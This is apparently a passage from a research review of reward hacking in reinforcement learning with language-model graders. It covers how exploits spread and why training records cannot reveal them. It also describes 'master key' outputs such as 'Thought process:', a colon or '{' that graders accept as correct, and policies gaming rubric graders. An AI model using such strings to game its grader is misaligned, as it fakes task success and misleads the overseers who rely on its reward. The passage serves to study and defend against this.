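The exploit spreads whenever the grader accepts it more often than it accepts an honest attempt. But it spreads slowly while it is rare, because training can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples, so the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny. The table breaks down the time the exploit takes to grow from 0.1% to 90% of outputs.

| Growth of the exploit | Share of the total time |
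|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% of outputs | 88% |
| From 1% to 10% | 9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 3% |

These shares are the same for any fixed difference in acceptance rates. A larger difference shortens the whole process, and an exploit that starts half as common takes about twice as long to emerge. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which triples them in a group with one accepted rollout and doubles them in a group with four, so the early phase is somewhat shorter than in the table.

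The exploit is easy to miss during that phase. With the acceptance rates from the stock-phrase example, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs raises the average reward by only 0.0005. A researcher who reads 100 random rollouts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Reading 100 accepted rollouts instead raises the chance to 46%, because the exploit is more common among them.

A run can therefore look healthy for most of its length and then deteriorate within a few steps. RLPT compared graders for 128 steps, which may have been too few to reveal such a change.

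A policy has many possible outputs and uses the same parameters for every prompt, which probably favors general exploits. Training reinforces a stock phrase on every document where it raises the grader's score, whereas learning the facts of one document helps little with the next.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

The two-option model treats the exploit as a single output with a fixed acceptance rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a more general case where a policy can produce many kinds of correct, wrong and exploiting responses. The analysis assumes that the verifier never changes, gives only 0 or 1, and accepts every correct response, so all its errors are false positives. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps.

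Under gradient flow, the average reward can never fall. Let *A* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let *h* be the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. The policy's true success rate is then

*C* = *A*(1 − *h*)

Suppose *A* rises from 40% to 50% while *h* rises from 20% to 30%. The success rate still improves, from 32% to 35%. If *h* rises to 40% instead, the success rate falls to 30%. Moya and colleagues show that reward rises while correctness falls during some part of training if and only if, at some moment,

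*A* · d*h*/d*t* > (1 − *h*) · d*A*/d*t*

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Correctness can therefore keep rising for a while even as the share of exploits grows.

They also derive when *h* grows. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. The share *h* grows if

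(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *h* · ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether moving from rejected responses towards correct ones also favors exploits over correct responses. When it is negative, learning the task holds the exploits back. The second term is never negative and increases with *h*, because a more common exploit contributes more to the gradient. This can create a feedback loop, but continued growth isn't certain because the directions also change during training.

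An exploit doesn't even need a higher acceptance rate than correct responses. In an example with one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response, the log-odds of the exploit against the correct response grow at the rate

(1 − *A*)(*p*_H − *p*_G)

Here *p*_H and *p*_G are the probabilities of the exploit and the correct response. Both earn a reward of 1, but training increases the lead of whichever is more probable at the start.

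Moya and colleagues tested the analysis in a simulation with eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 wrong responses that the verifier accepted (exploits), and 16 responses that it rejected. The verifier initially accepted two-thirds of what the policy produced. When exploits made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness both rose throughout the recorded period. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Replacing the simple policy with a small neural network gave the same pattern.

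Even when the starting share of exploits was fixed at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness fall early, fall late or keep rising. Two policies with the same error rate under the same grader may therefore develop differently.

Their test on a language model used a deliberately incomplete check. The policy, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, producing a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error in the first ten, so the policy could earn the reward by copying the hint without solving the problem.

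The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong final digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, using only 320 responses in total. The table shows averages over five runs for each of two such mixtures.

| Training mixture (correct / copied / rejected) | Accepted, before and after GRPO | Correct, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% |
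| 40% / 40% / 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% |

The reward approached its maximum while the policy almost stopped solving the task. With both mixtures, copying was already more common than solving before GRPO began, as in the three-response example. The researchers had put the hint in the prompt and taught the model to copy it, so the experiment shows how fast GRPO can amplify an established exploit, but not how a policy discovers one. RLPT's policy would have to find a weakness in its grader by chance.

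### What the training data cannot reveal

A rising reward could mean that the policy is improving or that it is exploiting the grader. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough, in general, to distinguish the two, even when it includes every prompt, response, verdict and update, along with anything calculated from them.

The argument compares two possible worlds in which the verifier gives identical verdicts. Every response it accepts is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Because training uses only the verdicts, it produces the same policy updates and the same record in both. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise its alarm equally often in both worlds, even though only the second contains exploits.

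Knowing that exploits exist doesn't reveal which accepted responses are exploits. The researchers construct another pair of worlds in which the accepted responses that are correct in one are wrong in the other, and vice versa, so any guess about a particular accepted response is right in only one world. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct responses. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy, a common safeguard, limits how much the policy changes but doesn't identify which accepted responses to avoid.

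These proofs rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but monitors may still work in practice because people usually know something about what a correct answer looks like. In RLPT, a reader can compare an accepted prediction with the real text and see that the year is wrong. That judgment adds new information. In the digit task, correctness reached 95.2% when training also used correctness labels for about a quarter of the accepted responses.

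## Empty answers that graders accept as correct

### A training run that failed

Graders sometimes accept outputs that any reader could see are wrong. Zhao and colleagues saw this when one of their training runs went wrong. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions from a set of 30,000 web-based examples. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with a reference answer. The outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, too short for most worked solutions. At the same time, there was a surge in the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

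The policy had stopped answering the questions and wrote only phrases that normally introduce a solution, such as *Solution* or *Thought process:*, but the grader kept rewarding it. Zhao and colleagues then gave the policy 5,000 other questions. Its whole output was *Thought Process:* for 94.26% of them and *Let's solve this problem step by step.* for another 3%. Eleven similar phrases made up most of the rest. The grader marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

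The run used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with four outputs per question. It also included a KL divergence penalty, a common safeguard, with a weight of 0.01. The penalty was evidently too weak to keep the model from adopting a phrase that earned a reward on nine out of ten questions.

### Ten keys and five datasets

To test whether other graders had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten fixed outputs as complete answers. They call these master keys, because each one works on many questions. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English phrases *Solution*, *Thought process:* and *Let's solve this problem step by step.* The last three are single words in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which they translate as *Solution*, although the Spanish word, *respuesta*, means *answer*.

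They submitted each key as the answer to about 18,250 questions from five datasets. None of the keys contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to label the results. The general-purpose graders received the question, the key and the reference, and replied only YES or NO. Their instructions told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so they should have rejected a key that was only a colon.

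The table shows the results next to each grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers. The average covers all ten keys and gives each dataset equal weight. The last column is the highest rate for a single key on a single dataset.

| Grader | Kappa with human labels | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
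| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade) | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | Not reported | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

For training, the highest rate matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one key that works. General-Verifier has a lower average than GPT-4o, but it accepted *Thought process:* on 87% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It accepted *Solution* on only 0.1% of the same problems. Claude 4 Sonnet was most vulnerable to a blank space, and GPT-4o to *Let's solve this problem step by step.*

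The rates also vary by dataset. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover many fields, while the other three contain math problems of increasing difficulty, from GSM8K (school arithmetic) to MATH (harder school problems) to AIME.

| Grader | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
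| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Testing a grader on a single dataset could easily mislead. Claude 4 Sonnet rarely accepts empty answers on general questions but accepts them on more than a quarter of the harder mathematics problems. GPT-4o does best on AIME, where Claude does worst.

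Of the five datasets, NaturalReasoning is probably the closest to RLPT's task, because its reference answers are often long and written in ordinary prose. Multi-sub RM almost never accepted a key on the other datasets, but it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time on this one. Master-RM, a grader that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject keys, also accepted them most often on NaturalReasoning. Longer references may make empty answers harder to reject, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

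### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a kappa of 0.88 with human labels but accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. These results are compatible because they describe different outputs. The 500 answers behind the kappa came from a model instructed to solve each problem, explain its thinking and finish with *Therefore, the answer is*. Nearly all of them were real attempts, whether right or wrong. This grader also does well on VerifyBench, which likewise consists of real attempts.

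Adding a few keys to such a test would barely change the result. If five of the 500 answers were master keys, a grader that accepts two-thirds of such keys would make three or four extra mistakes. Its raw agreement with people would fall by less than one percentage point and its kappa by roughly 0.01, well within the margin of error. But by the end of the failed run, almost every output was a key, and the same grader misjudged nine in ten of them.

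In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the graders, programs and tests that supply rewards. They found that almost all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They argue that these rates may understate how often a policy finds errors it can exploit, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

The master-key test has the opposite limitation, because it shows whether a grader accepts a key but not whether a policy would ever write one. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) make this point in *AdvJudge-Zero* about their own version of the test, which also replaces the whole answer with a short string, and they treat the result as a worst case. A policy that always writes a worked solution could train against a vulnerable grader for a long time without producing a key.

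### Larger graders and similar phrases

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and found that larger models were not consistently better at spotting empty answers. The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. It averaged 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 66.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The pattern was similar on all five datasets.

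The smallest model's grades hardly agreed with human labels, so its low rate is not a sign of skill. A grader that tends to reject answers will reject empty ones along with good ones. The pattern also may not hold outside the Qwen2.5 family, since the two Llama 3 graders, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both accepted empty answers roughly 80% of the time.

In one comparison, training made a larger difference than size. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on verdicts by the grader from the failed run, yet its average false positive rate was 1.1%, far below those of both models. It evidently learned to compare real answers without picking up the larger model's tendency to accept empty ones. Its prompt may also have helped, since each specialized grader used its own.

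Outputs other than the ten keys also work. To look for others, the researchers collected about 1.5 million words and short sentences from Wikipedia, a dictionary database and worked solutions. They used an embedding model to find the five entries closest to each of the three English keys, then picked two at random from each group of five. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted these six entries, averaged over the five datasets.

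| Original key | Average rate | Similar phrases and their average rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Let's solve this problem step by step.* | 34.8% | *Let's do this step by step.* (32.4%), *Let me solve it step by step.* (28.3%) |
| *Solution* | 29.8% | *Solution:* (25.4%), *The solution* (7.0%) |
| *Thought process:* | 19.0% | *mental process* (7.6%), *Thought experiment* (6.4%) |

A filter that blocked only the ten known keys would therefore miss others. But similarity in meaning doesn't predict success very well. *The solution* worked less than a quarter as often as *Solution*. The three most successful phrases look like the beginning of a worked answer, while *mental process* and *Thought experiment* don't.

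### Does the grader solve the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that models of different sizes grade in different ways. In their account, the smallest model compares surface text and rejects anything that obviously differs. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters respond to loose similarities, such as a shared unit or symbol, and accept too much. Mid-sized models properly compare the policy's answer with the reference. The largest models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, so they accept whatever the policy wrote whenever their solution matches the reference.

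The suggestion about loose similarity is hard to apply to these keys, because a colon has nothing in common with most reference answers. The idea about the largest models has some direct support, since the researchers noticed Claude 4 Sonnet solving questions instead of following its instructions, although they rarely saw this in other models. *Judging Against the Reference* also studies *knowledge-driven failures*, testing thirteen graders, including GPT-5.

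How often a grader accepts an empty answer depends on the key. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted *Solution* on 90.9% of AIME problems and the Japanese key on 12.9% of the same problems. On MATH, Claude 4 Sonnet's rates ranged from 1.8% to 57.7% across keys. These differences conflict with the explanation that a grader ignores the answer and checks the reference against its own solution, because the choice of key should then make no difference. The key might affect whether a grader starts solving the problem, but that effect would also need explaining.

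The explanation also predicts fewer false positives on harder problems, since the grader would solve fewer of them. The false positive rate falls from GSM8K to MATH to AIME for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, GPT-4o and GPT-o1, but it rises for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and for Claude 4 Sonnet, the only model the researchers mention seeing solve the questions.

Another check is to have the grader reason before its verdict, which gives it room to solve the problem. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then accepted each key on 92% to 97% of questions, the nearly uniform pattern expected if it was solving the problems itself. On AIME, though, its acceptance of *Solution* dropped from 90.9% to 45.7%. If it reached the right answer on fewer than half of these problems when reasoning at length, it is unlikely to have solved nine-tenths of them without writing out any reasoning.

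Zhao and colleagues' main evidence for self-solving is that removing the question from the prompt nearly eliminated the 72-billion-parameter model's errors on mathematics. A grader can't solve a question it hasn't seen. On NaturalReasoning, however, the error rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) also withheld the question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepted *Thought process:* as equivalent to the reference on 86% of 471 mathematics problems. Self-solving may therefore account for some false positives, especially when the grader reasons first, but not for those that occur without the question.

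Another possibility is that the grader fills in the missing answer. When the policy's text is only a heading, the reference is the only answer in the prompt, and the grader may treat it as the end of the policy's solution. Li, Wu and Liu observed something close to this when they trained a policy with General-Verifier as the grader. General-Verifier made up answers for truncated solutions that contained none, then approved them. This would explain why openings of solutions work so well, but not why the rates for different punctuation marks vary so much.

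### Newer graders

Li, Wu and Liu repeated the test with the same ten keys on six general-purpose graders, most of them newer than Zhao and colleagues' open models. They counted a question as a failure if at least one of the ten keys worked. Their failure rates are therefore higher than an average over keys would be, and are not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' results.

| Grader | Multi-subject RLVR | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
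|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.3% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 79.2% | 98.3% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.7% | 92.2% | 60.7% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.6% | 98.7% | 68.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.2% | 99.2% | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 93.0% | 55.1% | 37.4% |

Every grader accepted at least one key on more than 90% of GSM8K questions, so the weakness extends beyond the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Keys outside their list also work. The single word *Okay,* made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of answers, depending on the dataset.

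The results for specialized graders did not replicate. Zhao and colleagues found that one key alone fooled General-Verifier on 87% of AIME problems, but Li, Wu and Liu found that all ten keys together fooled it on at most 0.02% of questions in any dataset. Omni-Judge's rates fell similarly. Differences in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted the verdict may explain the gap. Li, Wu and Liu treat the verdict as a single yes-or-no token, while General-Verifier is usually prompted to reason step by step and give a final decision.

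They also reproduced the training failure with a newer grader. In ten runs, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B to grade its answers. They called a run collapsed if the grader accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong outputs that the grader accepted were empty. The policy learned this exploit without any examples of it, and the grader had no prefix rule that could make an empty output technically correct.

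A threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of outputs, so these collapses could be much milder than the one in Zhao and colleagues' run. The policy was also very small. With a policy of 7 billion parameters, Li, Wu and Liu got 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs, all below the threshold. A policy that can solve more of the problems gains less from an empty answer.

Results for more recent models are mixed. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 strings, including an opening curly bracket, on graders that included two models from 2026. They didn't show these graders the question, and told them to reject nonsensical answers. The table shows two of the strings.

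| Grader | Accepts *{* | Accepts *Thought process:* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |

The only other string Qwen3.8-27B accepted was the word *True*, on 0.4% of problems. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can reject these outputs without special training as a grader. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone bracket on more than 80% of problems, and it would have looked nearly safe in a test that used only *Thought process:*. A good result on known keys therefore doesn't rule out an unknown key that works on almost every problem.

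The wording of the prompt matters too. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted *Thought process:* for 12.1% of MATH problems and no GSM8K problems, compared with 86% here. Lyu and colleagues used different problems and asked for a 1 or 0 instead of YES or NO. Their result for Qwen3.8-27B may also depend on the prompt. The proprietary graders in Zhao and colleagues' test date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current graders.

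None of these three studies tested gpt-oss-120b, RLPT's main grader, or used predicted sentences. RLPT's average reward was low, roughly 0.10 or below, which is some evidence that the policy did not settle on a key that worked on most documents. Such a key would have raised the average towards its own acceptance rate, as happened when *Thought Process:* took over. But a key that worked on only one document in ten could have spread without any such jump.

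## How accurate graders come to be exploited during training

A policy can learn to exploit a grader even when that grader was chosen for scoring best on labelled answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a grader more accurate by fine-tuning it, but a policy then learned to fool it. Their main experiments use mathematics problems with short reference answers, so the grader has less to compare than it would with a predicted sentence.

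### Rules, a model and a combination of the two

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and labelled it correct or wrong. Two people then judged 1,000 answers, and their verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.93).

The researchers first tested three programs that compare answers using fixed rules. About 99% or more of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but the rules missed some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. The simplest program, which mostly compares strings of characters, recognized an average of 86% of correct answers. The other two recognized about 93%, and Huang and colleagues used one of these in training.

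They then built a hybrid grader, which applies the rules first and asks a language model only about answers that the rules reject. The model can then accept correct answers that the rules rejected because of their unusual form. But the rules also reject nearly all wrong answers, which then go to the model, so the hybrid doesn't protect against the model's false positives.

In the first training runs, the hybrid's model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no special training as a grader. The runs used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on the DeepscaleR dataset, with 1,024 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, the same numbers as in RLPT. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. The model helped even though it recognized only about half of the correct DeepscaleR answers that the rules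 had missed.

### A better score and a worse result

To improve the model, Huang and colleagues next had it judge answers to 1,000 other questions several times. They kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them, producing R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On answers that the rules had rejected, average recall rose from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%.

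The table shows how each grader did on labelled DeepscaleR answers and what happened when the researchers trained a policy with it. General-Verifier is a grader that another team fine-tuned.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Policy's best benchmark average | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | No |
| Rules and the untrained model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | No sign of it |
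| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | Yes |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | No sign of it |

The third grader's precision is only 0.3 points below the untrained model's, and its recall is slightly higher, so the precision and recall columns show no sign of a problem. The labelled answers were real attempts at the problems, as in other such tests.

General-Verifier was the most accurate of the three hybrids and its run stayed healthy, so the results do not mean that accuracy makes a grader easier to exploit. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the failure, because the prompts also differed. Huang and colleagues showed the question to both fine-tuned graders but not to the untrained model.

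### How a second reward exposed the failure

At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 sampled training questions and used GPT-4o to calculate an oracle reward, which did not influence training. For about 450 steps, the oracle reward stayed close to the training reward, which came from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The training reward then surged, but the oracle reward did not rise with it and fell steeply towards the end. The policy's benchmark accuracy also collapsed.

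Someone watching only the training reward would have seen a sudden improvement. The benchmark average of 55.6 doesn't show the collapse either, because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint could get a usable model from a run that later fails and report a gain of more than 14 points over the original model.

GPT-4o is an imperfect oracle. It labelled the data used to fine-tune the grader, so the two may share some errors, and it sometimes accepted empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But shared errors would narrow the gap between the two rewards, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

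In most of the exploits, the policy gave either a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long string of random characters. In a printed example of the first kind, the question asks for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference is 0.3. The grader describes the policy's answer as *{0.3}*, a set containing one number, and accepts it on the grounds that such a set is equivalent to the number itself. Because the policy gave only one character, the 0.3 can only have come from the reference or the question. This supports the idea that graders sometimes fill in a missing answer, although one example can't show how often that happens.

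In the random-text example, the grader copies out the string in its reasoning, then judges the two answers equivalent without comparing them. Asking a grader to reason before its verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning includes a comparison.

### Why the policy exploited only one of the graders

The untrained model had similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues gave the graders 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer to 471 problems, including symbols, random text and claims that the answer was correct. The untrained model accepted 12.3% of these on average and the fine-tuned version 18.8%. For symbols alone, the rates were 23.6% and 29.5%. Fine-tuning reduced the acceptance rate for random text from 20.8% to 10.6%, although the policy later got text of that kind accepted.

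The researchers suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the untrained model. It is also possible that the exploit brought too little reward. In a healthy run on the same dataset, the average reward rose from 0.43 to about 0.55, so an honest attempt succeeded roughly half the time. A symbol that works a quarter of the time would get less reward on average, except on problems that the policy can hardly ever solve. Some individual strings probably worked far more often than the average for their type, but a policy would have to find one of them.

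Chance may also have played a part. *SimHack* (2026) examined 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems and found that the start of reward hacking depended on the training settings and on randomness during training, as well as on the policy's initial tendency to cheat. The paper's simulator predicted the start with a median error of 11.3%, more accurate than a prediction from five real runs with the same settings. A single run without visible hacking is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

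### The same failure on science questions

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and with WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test the policy trained on WebInstruct-Verified.

| Training data | Rules only | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Step at which its reward left the oracle reward |
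|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | About 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | About 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | About 200 |

The science run failed earliest and did the most damage. After about 200 steps, the training reward diverged from the oracle reward, and the gap grew to roughly 0.2. The policy's best score was 35.9, slightly below the 36.4 it had before training.

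The earlier failure may have happened because the rules worked badly on these answers. The program used in training recognized only 47% of the correct ones, so the language model judged more of the answers. Avoiding language models altogether would also have hurt performance, since the policy trained with General-Verifier beat the one trained with rules by 3.6 points.

RLPT has no program to handle the easy cases, so every reward depends on a language model. If that explanation is right, the science run is a better guide to RLPT than the mathematics runs. But the researchers ran each combination only once, so the order of the three failures could be partly due to chance.

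### Partial matches in long answers

A stronger judge can easily recognize that a bracket is not an answer, but a policy that writes longer texts can exploit a grader less obviously, by getting credit for content that is only partly there. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader credits.

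Each decision resembles part of RLPT's task, because the grader has to judge whether a text expresses a particular piece of content. Unlike RLPT's task, this one has no reference text.

The researchers used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check the grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

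exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

The experiment used two graders to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, RLPT's default grader). Each grader's agreement with the panel was measured on the policy's answers before training. The third column shows wrong credits as a share of all judgments, so it isn't the usual false positive rate.

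| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel | Wrong credits | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

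With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also stopped improving, peaking at 0.293 after 200 steps and falling to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem with the weak grader, also starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

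The upward trend in wrong new credits is better evidence of exploitation than their level. Answers and verdicts both vary between checkpoints, so a grader that makes mistakes will produce some wrong new credits even if the policy learns nothing. This may explain much of the rate with gpt-oss-120b, which stayed between 15% and 28%.

The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other answers, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. In medicine, it scored 80.2, and the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been reasonable, although requiring all three members to agree reduces that risk. The researchers trained with each grader only once per subject.

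### The kinds of error that remain with a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 53,447 wrong credits. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 21.1%, the answer was merely on the right topic. In 17.9%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made.

All three errors could occur in RLPT. Suppose the reference is again *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded*. A grader that credits partial matches might accept *The factory closed in 1974 because of a strike*. One that judges by topic might accept *The flood of 1974 damaged much of the town*. One that infers unstated claims might accept *The workers lost their jobs after the flood* because it infers a closure from the job losses.

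The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors. A stronger grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and a policy trained for longer might still find them.

The results for gpt-oss-120b are encouraging for RLPT, but the grader's work there is easier because a rubric lists the required content point by point. The grader also writes an explanation with each verdict. RLPT's grader must identify the facts in the prediction, find the corresponding part of the reference, and give a single score without an explanation.

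Training with an accurate grader can also go wrong because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the same models preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

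RLPT's prefix rule has a similar omission, but with the opposite effect. It sets no minimum length, so an oracle that applied the same rule would also accept very short predictions, and the difference between the grader's reward and the oracle's would stay small.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the weak grader's failure without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt:

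Δ = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)], per token

A Δ near zero means the policy already tends to write what it would write if it could see the criteria. In all four runs, Δ closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, Δ stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward was still rising. In RLPT, the equivalent of the rubric would be the hidden sentence, which the policy could copy. Δ would then mostly measure the probability the policy assigns to that sentence without seeing it, which might still be a useful check.

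### Training with an exact measure of the truth

GPT-4o and the panel can only estimate the true reward, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate it. The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks each action a software agent tries to take. The policy reads the rules, an action and the gate's decision, then writes an explanation of two to four sentences. Each action has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, whose values can be combined in 124,416 ways.

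Suppose a gate blocks every action in which an intern sends data to a public website. The role and the destination are then enough to settle the decision, and the other features don't matter. Because the program can try every combination, it can find all the smallest sets of features that settle a decision. Let *E* be the features that an explanation cites, *M* one of these smallest sets, and *U* all the features that appear in any of them:

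precision = |*E* ∩ *U*| / |*E*|

recall = the largest value of |*E* ∩ *M*| / |*M*| over all the sets *M*

The true reward is the F1 of these two numbers, minus penalties for a long explanation or the wrong decision. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and several flawed versions of it, and calculated the true reward of every rollout. The policy started at 0.731 on gates not seen in training. Where the table shows two values, they come from two runs.

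| Reward used in training | True reward afterwards | Excess of training reward over true reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | 0 |
| Exact formula, but a language model lists the cited features | 0.865 | 0.04 |
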